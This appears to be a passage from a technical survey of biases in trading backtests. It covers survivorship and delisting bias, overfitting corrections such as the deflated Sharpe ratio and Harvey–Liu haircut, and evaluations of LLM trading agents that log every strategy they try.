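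Carhart and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They sorted funds into ten groups each year by past performance and measured each group's performance over the following year. Past winners clearly beat past losers when closed funds were included, although exposure to common investment styles explained most of the difference. The difference shrank when the sample was limited to survivors. The mechanism Brown and colleagues described is real, but among US mutual funds survivorship seems to have hidden some persistence rather than created it.

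### Stocks that leave the exchange

A database that includes failed companies still has survivorship bias if their records stop before the final loss. An exchange delists a stock, ending its trading there, when the company goes bankrupt, breaks the exchange's rules or is taken over. After a bankruptcy, shareholders may still be able to sell in the less regulated over-the-counter market, usually at a much lower price. The change from the last exchange price to this later price is the delisting return. A backtest that omits this return in effect sells the stock at the last exchange price, which most real investors could not have done.

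*The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (Shumway, 1997) found that CRSP's database of US stock returns lacked correct delisting returns for most stocks delisted for negative reasons since 1962. Shumway used over-the-counter prices to show that the missing returns were large. The delistings were generally a surprise, so earlier price falls did not already account for the loss.

Shumway and Warther (1999), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, estimated that replacing each missing return after a performance-related delisting with −55% would correct the bias in Nasdaq stock returns. If 4% of the stocks in a portfolio were delisted for poor performance each year, leaving out these losses would overstate its annual return by 2.2 percentage points. A well-known earlier finding was that small companies on Nasdaq earned higher returns than large ones, but after the correction Shumway and Warther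 found no evidence that this had ever been true.

Missing failures can also make a strategy look worse than it was. *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies* (Beaver, McNichols and Price, 2007) added companies' delisting years back into the data. Returns rose for strategies based on earnings, cash flows and book value relative to price, but fell for one based on accruals, the part of earnings not yet received in cash. Delisting companies were unusually common in the lowest tenth on all these measures. The earnings strategy bets against the companies in its lowest tenth, so it gains when they collapse, whereas the accruals strategy buys the companies in its lowest tenth and loses.

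### Records that begin with a success

Selection can also happen when a fund enters a database. A fund that joins after three good years may supply its earlier returns, and the database then shows them as if it had covered the fund all along. Funds that have had three bad years are less likely to join, so the database overstates past returns, an error called backfill bias.

Incubation can produce such records. A fund company starts several small funds with its own money, opens the most successful to the public and quietly closes the rest. Suppose it starts five funds whose managers have no skill, and their yearly returns vary around the market's with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the five will beat the market by about 5.8 points on average in the first year. If the database includes that fund's history from before it opened to the public, it will show the excellent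 first year but contain no record of the other four funds.

The correction is to delete all returns from before the fund joined the database or opened to the public. This requires knowing the date and shortens records that are often short already. Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens (2010), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, found no significant outperformance by new mutual funds, which suggests that flattering early records did little to raise their average returns. Hedge funds are probably more exposed to this bias because they can choose whether to report to a database.

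### What the corrections leave behind

Building a database that includes defunct funds is laborious. Carhart gathered many of the missing returns from magazines, newspapers and old printed reports. Still, 250 of the 725 funds that disappeared had no exact closing date, and 53 had no return data. Carhart and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the bias.

A complete database doesn't help if the analysis then removes the short-lived funds. Many studies require each fund to have a minimum number of years of returns, which excludes funds that closed early. Fund researchers often call this look-ahead bias, although it concerns which funds the test includes rather than what information a trade uses. *Eliminating Biases in Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance from a Survivorship Free Sample* shows that standard methods typically remain biased even on data that include closed funds.

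Measuring each fund separately can introduce the opposite error. Suppose every fund gains or loses 10% each year with equal probability, and closes if it loses in its first year. Half the funds end with a one-year record of −10%. The other half average 5% a year over two years. The average across funds is −2.5%, although every fund's expected return was zero, because the losing funds closed before later returns could dilute their losses. Averaging the returns of all open funds year by year gives the right answer in this case. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, estimated that this error makes the average fund's alpha look about 1% a year too low, as large as the ordinary survivorship bias over long samples.

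A substitute delisting return of −55% is an average, so it suits a portfolio of hundreds of small stocks better than a portfolio of five, where the loss on one failed stock could be anywhere from modest to total.

For large companies, a researcher can use index membership as of each date. A simulated trade in March 2008 is then limited to companies that were in the S&P 500 that month, including those that later failed. The backtest needs prices for companies whose shares no longer trade, and its results provide little evidence about smaller companies, which the index leaves out.

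### Trading agents on famous stocks

Most published tests of trading agents skip this step and use a handful of today's best-known companies. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests behind nine LLM systems. FinMem was tested on five stocks and FinAgent on six, both over six months, and TradingAgents was tested on three stocks over three months. The widest tests covered 100 stocks for at most two years.

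Choosing stocks with hindsight can distort returns far more than leaving closed funds out of a fund database. Li and colleagues cite fund studies in which the distortion was 0.1% to 0.9% a year. The 56 large companies in Wang's rta-bench-1, chosen from today's list, returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund.

To test published agents more fairly, Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a backtesting framework with prices, news and company filings from 2000 to 2024. They first ran the agents under the original conditions, on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from October 2022 to April 2023. The agent FinMem had a published Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla, but their runs produced 0.93 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o. Both were above the −0.34 from buying and holding Tesla. On Microsoft, the published ratio was 1.44, but the new runs produced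 −0.55 and 0.79, both below the 0.97 from buying and holding.

Next they extended the test of the same four stocks to 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each stock's history allowed. Tesla was the only stock on which the agents clearly earned higher annual returns than buying and holding. Even there, FinMem's Sharpe ratio was 0.64, against 0.63 for buying and holding. On Netflix it was 0.29, against 0.62.

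The last test replaced the four famous stocks with stocks picked at the start of each year from the S&P 500 as it stood then, including companies that later delisted. Li and colleagues tried four selection rules: five stocks at random, recent winners, the least volatile stocks, and a method from an earlier agent called FinCon that selects strong stocks that don't move together. Depending on the rule, the test covered between 63 and 91 different stocks over the two decades. Each strategy traded one stock at a time, and the results are averages across stocks. The table includes ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts prices from past prices.

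| | Random five: Sharpe ratio | Random five: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

Buying and holding beat both agents by a statistically significant margin on random stocks, recent winners and low-volatility stocks. FinAgent had the highest return of any strategy on recent winners, at 14.0%, but its returns swung widely. Its estimated alpha there was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35, so luck could easily explain it. The agents also held too little stock when markets rose. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, against 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when the index lost at least 20%, the ratios were −0.38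 and −0.28.

FINSABER addresses survivorship bias by using historical lists of stocks, and look-ahead bias in the data by restricting inputs by date. Testing on many stocks and years also leaves less room to pick the best of many attempts. However, FINSABER doesn't remove what the models may have learned about 2004 to 2024 in training. Li and colleagues argue that such knowledge would help the agents, which makes the agents' failure to beat simple strategies stronger evidence against them.

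The results don't show how much of the published advantage came from survivorship bias. Most of that advantage had already disappeared when the agents traded the same four winning stocks over a longer period. Testing only on winners also inflates the returns of buying and holding at least as much as those of an agent that sometimes holds cash, so comparing the two on the same stocks cancels part of the bias. The risk of bias is greater when a study compares an agent trading hand-picked stocks with a market index. FINSABER's long tests cover only two agents, both running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models might do better.

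### Retired models and failed runs

Rankings of agents can also omit failures. Companies retire old models, runs crash before the test ends, and organisers may leave out a season that went badly. Suppose a benchmark starts 20 runs and 4 of them crash. If the 16 finished runs average a 6% return and the other 4 would have averaged −4%, the average for all 20 is 4%, so dropping the crashed runs overstates it by 2 percentage points.

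Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a ranking of trading agents, so the case for it is inferred from the fund studies. Its size would depend on why entries disappear. Companies usually retire a model because they have a newer one. That has little to do with trading results, so removing the old model may hardly bias the average return. Leaving out crashed runs is a bigger concern if the crashes happen mostly in turbulent markets, when losses are also largest. An organiser who drops agents after several bad seasons would create the conditions in which Carhart and colleagues found that the bias grows with time.

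The remedy is to publish every run that started and to decide in advance how to score failures. In rta-bench-1, a failed model call stays in the record and the agent keeps its portfolio for that step. A retired model is harder to handle because it can't trade the next season. Its old results should stay in the ranking, but comparisons with newer models are fair only over periods when both traded.

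### Training text about survivors

Even with a correct list of stocks, a model may favour survivors because of its training text. Kong and colleagues argue that this text contains more about large, successful companies than about those that failed, so a model may underestimate how often companies fail. Test questions can have the same slant, because those written from later news coverage will rarely cover companies that quietly went out of business.

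There is some evidence for the preference, but less for its cause. Kong and colleagues cite one study in which LLMs tended to favour large companies when the evidence conflicted, and another in which models were more confident about larger companies. But large companies attract more coverage whether or not they survive, so size alone could explain both results. A better test would compare how favourably a model rates companies that were equally large at the time, half of which later failed. Even then, a preference for the survivors could come from the model having memorised which companies failed.

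## Backtest overfitting and the corrections for it

A published trading strategy is usually the best of several versions that its author tried. Its reported result tends to be too high because the author chose the version for its high result, even if every backtest used point-in-time data, a historical list of stocks and realistic fills.

Backtest overfitting is an error in how a strategy is chosen from multiple backtests. A reviewer can find look-ahead bias by examining the winning strategy's data and code, but can't detect overfitting that way.

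*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (Sun and Lyuu, 2022) demonstrates overfitting on 800 days of prices generated from a random walk, on which no strategy can have an expected profit. The trading rule bought on a fixed day of the month, held for a set number of days and sold early if the loss reached a limit. Sun and Lyuu tried every combination of settings on the first 400 days, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62. The same settings scored −1.02 on the next 400 days and averaged about zero on 2,000 new random walks, because they had matched accidental rises in the first 400 days.

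### The best of many worthless strategies

The size of this effect follows from the uncertainty in a single Sharpe ratio. Suppose a researcher tests N independent strategies on y years of data, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each measured Sharpe ratio is a random draw with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√y. Multiplying it by √y gives a draw from the standard normal distribution, so the problem is to find the average value of the largest of N such draws.

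Let Φ(x) be the chance that one draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The chance that all N draws fall below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. At the level Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), which one draw in N exceeds on average, this chance is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%. At the higher level Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), where e is 2.718, it is about 69%. As N grows, the distribution of the largest draw approaches a fixed shape, the Gumbel distribution, whose average lies 57.7% of the way from the lower level to the higher one. The exact fraction is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ ≈ 0.5772. Dividing by √y converts the result back into an annual Sharpe ratio:

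expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))] ÷ √y

For ten trials, the bracket is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. Over five years, the best of ten worthless strategies therefore has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 ÷ √5 = 0.70 on average.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, turn the formula around to find how long a backtest must be. If an investor is impressed by a Sharpe ratio of S, the length at which the best worthless strategy averages exactly S is

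minimum backtest length ≈ (bracket ÷ S)² years

This is always less than 2 ln N ÷ S², which is easier to calculate but can be much too high. For 45 trials and a Sharpe ratio of 1, the simpler formula gives 7.6 years, while the full formula gives five.

| Independent trials | Expected best, 5 years | Expected best, 20 years | Minimum length for a Sharpe ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.5 years |
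| 45 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 10.6 years |

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises fastest over the first few trials. With five years of data, going from one trial to ten raises it from zero to 0.70, while going from ten to 1,000 only about doubles it. With two years of data, seven trials are enough to raise it to about 1.

At the minimum backtest length, the best worthless strategy still reaches the target a little under half the time. A shorter backtest is therefore suspect, but exceeding the minimum does not rule out overfitting.

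The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which versions of the same rule rarely are. In another example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and tried 8,800 combinations of settings for a monthly trading rule. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which would normally imply a chance of less than 1% that the true ratio is below zero. Yet 8,800 independent trials should have produced a best of about 1.9. Buying on the eleventh trading day of the month and holding for four days is nearly the same strategy as holding for five, so the search amounted to far fewer than 8,800 independent trials. A best of 1.27 is about what 100 independent trials would produce, although a single example allows only a rough estimate.

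A worthless strategy chosen this way should earn nothing afterwards, before costs. Bailey and colleagues show that it can do worse if returns tend to reverse. In one simulation, they forced every random path to have the same average over the whole period, so a path that did unusually well in the first half had to do badly in the second. They conclude that a good backtest can signal future losses. That conclusion depends on the reversal they built in, and it wouldn't hold for a strategy whose later returns are unrelated to its earlier ones.

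### White's Reality Check

The economist Halbert White proposed a test in 2000 that doesn't need independent trials or normally distributed returns. Instead of a formula, his Reality Check uses the returns of all the strategies the researcher tried. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, set out the steps, which for average returns are:

1. Subtract the benchmark's return from each strategy's return in every period, and average the differences. Record the best average.
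2. Create an artificial history by drawing periods at random from the real one, allowing repeats. Use the same periods for every strategy.
3. Calculate each strategy's average in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest result exceeds the real best average.

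Step 3 removes each strategy's apparent advantage but keeps its volatility and its correlation with the others. Suppose the best of 50 rules beat the benchmark by 4 percentage points a year, and in 180 of 1,000 artificial histories at least one rule beat it by more than that through luck. The p-value is then 0.18, which is weak evidence that the best rule has a real advantage, even if that rule would pass an ordinary test by itself.

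White drew blocks of consecutive periods so that the artificial histories would keep some of the dependence between one day and the next. The test still assumes that returns behave the same way over time. It can also be too strict, because it treats even clearly bad strategies as if they matched the benchmark, so including many hopeless, volatile rules makes it harder for a good one to pass. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) describes two later refinements. Peter Hansen's 2005 test detects real outperformance more often, and a stepwise method that Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published the same year identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark, rather than testing only the best.

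### The Harvey and Liu haircut

Investors who don't have the returns of the rejected strategies often just halve the reported Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu replace this rule of thumb with a "haircut" that depends on the strength of the result and the number of trials. In the simplest version, with independent trials, they convert the Sharpe ratio into a t-statistic and find its p-value, then adjust that for N trials:

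adjusted p-value = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

They then find the Sharpe ratio that would have this p-value in a single test. For example, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of about 0.0008. With 200 trials, the adjusted p-value is 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, a haircut of nearly 60%.

Harvey and Liu applied this to three known strategies for US stocks. One buys stocks with high earnings relative to price, one buys recent winners, and one buys stocks with low betas. Each also shorts stocks with the opposite characteristic.

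| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Haircut, 10 trials | Haircut, 50 trials | Haircut, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earnings | 0.43 | 2.99 | 26.6% | 50.0% | 61.6% |
| Recent winners | 0.67 | 4.70 | 10.9% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Low beta | 0.78 | 7.29 | 4.6% | 7.9% | 9.3% |

Halving every Sharpe ratio would therefore reduce the low-beta strategy's ratio too much and, at 100 trials, the high-earnings strategy's too little. These ratios exclude trading costs, so the real figures are lower even before any haircut.

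When trials are correlated, the simple formula does not apply. Harvey and Liu use three other adjustments and illustrate them with six strategies whose p-values are 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Without adjustment, five pass at the 5% level.

- **Bonferroni** multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Only the strategy at 0.005 passes, with an adjusted value of 0.03.
- **Holm** multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Two strategies pass.
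- **Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY)** starts from the largest p-value and multiplies the one in position i by (6 ÷ i) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6), never letting an adjusted value rise above that of the next larger p-value. The largest stays unchanged. Four strategies pass.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false discovery, while BHY limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Harvey and Liu prefer BHY for investing, where an investor with a portfolio of many strategies can tolerate a few that don't work.

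Holm and BHY also need the p-values of the other strategies, which are usually unknown when a strategy is new. Harvey and Liu draw them from a model based on more than 300 published strategies that also allows for unpublished ones. The haircut therefore depends partly on how well the model describes the searches people actually carried out.

Small adjustments to a strategy are easy to leave out of the count. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, of the hedge fund firm Capital Fund Management, model a researcher who has a real but modest strategy and must reach a certain Sharpe ratio before an investment committee will accept it. If the backtest falls short, the researcher changes a filter or removes a type of asset until it passes. They assume that these changes improve past results but slightly worsen future ones. With a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3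 to 0.5 and a threshold of about 0.7, the backtest overstates future performance by a factor of about two. This supports the old 50% rule for a typical strategy of this kind, but the factor would be smaller if some of the changes were real improvements.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The methods above compare a result with a world in which nothing works. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares it directly with the expected best of N worthless trials. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for both the choice among trials and returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The formula is

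deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period rather than per year, and T is the number of periods. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are (3 for a normal distribution). The hurdle SR₀ is

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

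where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.9 over ten years of monthly returns, or 0.26 per month. If it was the only trial and its returns are normal, the probability that its true ratio is above zero is 99.7%. If it was the best of 20 independent trials whose Sharpe ratios varied as much as chance alone would produce, the benchmark rises from zero to 0.17 per month, or 0.60 per year. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 0.82, below the 0.95 that researchers usually require. If the returns also have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, it falls to 0.79.

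Short tests produce very high hurdles. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated trading strategies on 139 days of data after logging 545 trials. The hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of its strategies came close. Most of the logged trials had recorded measures other than Sharpe ratios, such as losses, so the study set V to the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio instead of the variance across trials. The choice of V matters in other studies too. If some trials were truly much worse than others, the variance across trials is larger than noise alone would produce, and the poor trials raise the hurdle for the best one.

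A deflated Sharpe ratio measures how surprising the result would be if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were no higher than the hurdle. It doesn't account for how plausible the strategy was beforehand, so a value of 0.95 doesn't mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of being good.

### Estimating what the winner is worth

An investor who accepts a strategy still needs to know what return to expect from it. A haircut Sharpe ratio is a poor guide because it measures the strength of the evidence, not the likely size of the true ratio. An obvious alternative is to subtract the expected effect of luck from the best-performing strategy's ratio. Pav (2026) compared this with several other methods in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, using simulated strategies whose true ratios were known.

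The James–Stein estimator did best in most of the realistic settings. It moves the winner's ratio towards the average of all the trials:

estimate = average + s × (best − average)

The factor s is roughly the share of the variance among the trials that noise can't explain. Suppose 100 strategies have four years of data each, so noise alone would give their Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of 0.5. If the measured ratios average 0.1 and have a standard deviation of 0.7, about half the variance comes from real differences in skill. A best ratio of 1.9 then becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.8, or about 1.0. Subtracting the expected effect of luck instead would give 0.63.

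The lower figure is too pessimistic when skill varies in this way, because the winner is then likely to be better than average. If the strategies don't differ in skill, s falls to about zero and the estimate is the average. Pav found that James–Stein did less well when strategies were either good or bad with nothing in between, so it isn't the best choice for every search.

### Hold-out data and the probability of backtest overfitting

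Many researchers guard against overfitting by holding out part of the data, choosing a strategy on the rest, and testing it once on the held-out part. This works if the researcher tests only once. Harvey and Liu point out that someone whose strategy fails the test may revise it and try again, which makes the held-out data part of the search. A researcher also knows roughly what markets did during the held-out period and can choose a strategy with that in mind.

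Splitting the data also has a drawback. Researchers may miss good strategies if the period for choosing is short, and they can't distinguish good strategies from lucky ones if the period for testing is short. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) cites advice against holding out data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. The paper proposes combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which uses every part of the data for both choosing and testing.

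The method starts with a table of the returns of every strategy tried, split by time into an even number of equal blocks. It chooses half the blocks, finds the strategy that did best on them, and ranks that strategy against the others on the remaining half. It then repeats this for every possible choice of half the blocks:

probability of backtest overfitting = splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median ÷ all splits

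Here is a small example with three strategies and four blocks, ranked by average return to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy X | 5% | 1% | −1% | −1% |
| Strategy Y | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Strategy Z | −2% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

Strategy X does best on blocks A and B but comes last on C and D. There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks, and in five of them the strategy that does best on the chosen blocks comes last on the other two. The exception is B and D, where strategy Y does best, and Y comes second on A and C. The probability of backtest overfitting is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to choose half of them.

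This probability measures how well the selection method works and gives little information about the chosen strategy's profits. If all the strategies are equally profitable, the winner will rank below the median out of sample about half the time, even though any of them would have made money. The probability can also be low when every strategy loses money, if one reliably loses the least.

Koshiyama and Firoozye raise two objections. Many splits put later blocks before earlier ones, so the method preserves chronological order less fully than its inventors suggest. The splits also share many blocks, so their results are strongly correlated, and 12,870 splits provide much less evidence than 12,870 independent tests would.

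### Purging and embargo

Cross-validation can also leak information from the test period into training, because training examples can overlap in time with the test. Suppose a model learns to predict returns over the next 20 trading days, and the test covers days 401 to 600 of a 1,000-day history. The training example for day 395 includes the return up to day 415, so the model learns part of what happened in the test period.

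Purging removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps with that of a test example. Here it removes the examples from days 381 to 400, and a similar number just after the test, because the outcome for day 600 runs to day 620. An embargo removes more examples after the test, for instance those from the next 50 days, because their inputs, such as trailing averages, still contain prices from the test period, and markets may still be reacting to events in that period. No embargo is needed before the test, because inputs there can't contain later prices.

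Marcos López de Prado, who introduced both corrections, also combined them with repeated splits. If a researcher divides the history into six groups and tests on two at a time, there are 15 splits and each group appears in five tests. The researcher can then join the results into five complete test histories, which show how much performance depends on the split. Training on data from after the test period is acceptable for comparing models, but it doesn't simulate what an investor could have done.

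Purging and embargo prevent a form of leakage, but they don't correct for the number of trials. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe a trading platform that uses cross-validation with purging and embargo while searching for the best settings. They note that the winning result is still the best of many noisy ones, even though each comes from data the model wasn't trained on.

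### Evidence from later performance

Several studies have compared strategies' backtests with their later performance. In 2016, Thomas Wiecki and colleagues examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, an online platform where users wrote and tested trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after its author had finished it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

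That figure alone overstates the evidence for overfitting, because an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even backtests without overfitting would have predicted the later ratios poorly. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap between backtest and later performance to changes in the market as well as overfitting. The gap was larger for strategies whose authors had run more backtests, which is more specific evidence of overfitting.

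In a 2016 paper, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less than in the original studies between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% less after publication. Investors were unlikely to have copied a strategy before it was published, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

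Products that banks sell to investors did worse. In 2017, Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests and live results of 215 rule-based strategies from investment banks. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73%, and complex strategies fell by more than simple ones. Overfitting would produce this difference, because strategies with more settings allow more trials. Worse markets, or too many investors following similar rules, may also have contributed to the fall. Banks also have a reason to launch the strategies with the best backtests, which would make the drop larger than in academic work.

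It is harder to show that the corrections identify which strategies will last. Santoni and colleagues built a score from five checks, including the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real advantage above one without it 98.9% of the time, though a version of the deflated Sharpe ratio alone did so 98.8% of the time. On real data they had not used before, the score had almost no correlation with later results (0.013). This result is more credible because it counts against their own commercial product. But few of the real strategies seem to have had any lasting advantage, so there was little for the score to detect.

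### Are most published factors false?

A factor is a characteristic, such as a low price relative to earnings, that seems to explain why some stocks earn more than others. In a 2016 paper, Harvey, Liu and Heqing Zhu counted at least 316 published factors and argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. They recommended requiring a t-statistic of at least 3, instead of 2, for a new factor.

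Other researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion. In 2022, Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt portfolios from 319 published stock characteristics. Of the 161 that had been clearly significant in the original papers, 98% again had t-statistics above 1.96. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen tested 153 factors in data from 93 countries and reported in 2023 that about 82% replicated in the US.

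These results conflict less than they seem, because "replicate" can mean different things. Chen and Zimmermann showed that the original calculations were right, but a factor found by searching through noise would pass the same test, since the noise is still in the data. The international evidence from Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen is a stronger response to the charge of overfitting, because most of the original authors had searched only US data. However, stock markets move together, so the 93 countries do not provide 93 independent tests.

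The remaining disagreement is partly about how many trials took place. Harvey, Liu and Zhu regard 316 as an undercount, because researchers rarely publish factors that fail, and every unseen failure makes the published successes less convincing. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen treat many factors as variations on 13 themes. If ten slightly different measures of how cheap a stock is all predict returns, they support one another, so publishing more factors can strengthen the evidence. In an earlier study of 156 portfolios, Chen and Zimmermann estimated that selective publication had inflated returns by only about 12%. The returns of published factors vary more than luck alone would produce, which suggests that many of the factors are real.

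The other disagreement is about how plausible a factor was before anyone tested it. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, and a test at the 5% level detects 80% of those that work. If 50 ideas work, the tests find 40 of them and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the discoveries are false. If 300 work, the tests find 240 real factors and 35 false ones, so only 13% are false. When only 50 work, raising the hurdle to a t-statistic of 3 cuts the false discoveries from about 48 to about three, but also cuts the real ones from 40 to about 21. Harvey, Liu and Zhu accept that a factor derived from economic theory should face a lower hurdle than one found by searching. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen start by assuming that a factor earns nothing, then adjust that estimate using evidence from related factors.

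McLean and Pontiff's figures fit the optimistic view better. If half of the published factors were pure luck and the other half kept their full returns, average returns should have fallen by about half once the original data ended, but they fell by only 26%. This result doesn't extend to the typical new strategy, because academic factors went through at least some review and many have an economic explanation. A search over thousands of technical rules probably starts with a far smaller share of ideas that work.

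### Counting the trials

All these corrections need information that researchers rarely keep. The haircut and the deflated Sharpe ratio need the number of independent trials, while the Reality Check and the probability of backtest overfitting need the returns of every strategy tried. Bailey and colleagues write that researchers almost never report the number of trials behind a published backtest, and that without it nobody can assess the risk of overfitting.

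Even with a complete log of trials, someone has to decide how many were really different. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) tried 2,304 versions of a strategy and grouped those with similar returns into nine clusters. Counting nine trials gave a hurdle of 0.11 per month and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.40. If the variance across trials had stayed the same, counting all 2,304 would have raised the hurdle to about 0.25 and reduced the deflated ratio to about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but a better one could pass or fail depending on how the researcher formed the clusters.

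It is also unclear whose trials to count. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same data should be penalised for one another's trials, and whether anyone can design a strategy without already knowing some financial history. A researcher who tests one momentum rule has run one trial, but chose momentum because hundreds of earlier studies had tried other ideas on mostly the same price data.

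Readers who don't know the number of trials can estimate how many would explain the result by chance. A Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over five years is about what the best of 150 independent worthless strategies would reach. That many trials is plausible if the author adjusted four settings with a few values each, but much less likely if the strategy had only one setting and came from a theory published before the data began. This estimate is cruder than an actual count, which is easier to get when software runs the whole search, as in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), where a single program logs every strategy the agents propose.

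## Agents that search for strategies and report the best

An LLM agent can propose a trading strategy, backtest it and use the result to try a variation, many times over, before a person sees any of it. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) reports that searches through 100 strategies with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost about $1.80 each and took between 28 and 80 minutes. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1.13 on average over five years of data, so an hour of an agent's work can produce an impressive backtest by luck alone. An operator who sees only the best strategy can't tell how many others the agent tried.

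The same software can count the trials. Human researchers seldom log every trial, because they test ideas in different scripts and drop some after a quick look at a chart. An agent usually has to call a program to run each backtest, and that program can record every call.

### A search limited to approved tools

*What survives honest evaluation?* describes a system that combines such a log with protection against look-ahead bias. The agent builds a strategy by calling tools instead of writing code. The tools add an input (such as the return over the last 252 days), combine inputs into a score, and choose a rule for turning scores into a portfolio. They accept only inputs from an approved list, none of which uses future data. The backtest program calculates scores from data up to one day's close and holds the resulting portfolio from the next day. The agent can't request tomorrow's return,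 so the protection doesn't rely on a prompt telling it not to look ahead.

If the agent makes an invalid request, the tool returns an error, and the agent can correct the request. In an earlier version, the model wrote whole strategies without these checks, and all 60 attempts failed because they contained invalid inputs or settings. With the tools, 99 of GPT-4.1's 100 strategies were valid.

The study tested the system on two sets of investments:

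| | US stocks | Funds |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could trade | The 200 most traded of 453 large companies, updated every 21 trading days | 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin |
| Design period | 2017–2021 | 2007–2016 |
| Held-out period | 2022–2025 | 2017–2025 |

The agent saw results only from the design period. Every backtest included trading costs and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them. The stock list still has some survivorship bias because it comes from a current list and includes only eight companies that left the market during the test.

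In the main search, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for US stocks, using prompts that rotated through ideas such as momentum and low volatility. The reference strategies brought the total to 102 logged trials. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account, and reselected its stocks each month. Its Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts. The luck threshold, the best ratio expected from chance alone in 102 trials, was 1.21. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45, so the strategy was about 1.1 standard errors above the threshold. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the usual cutoff of 0.95.

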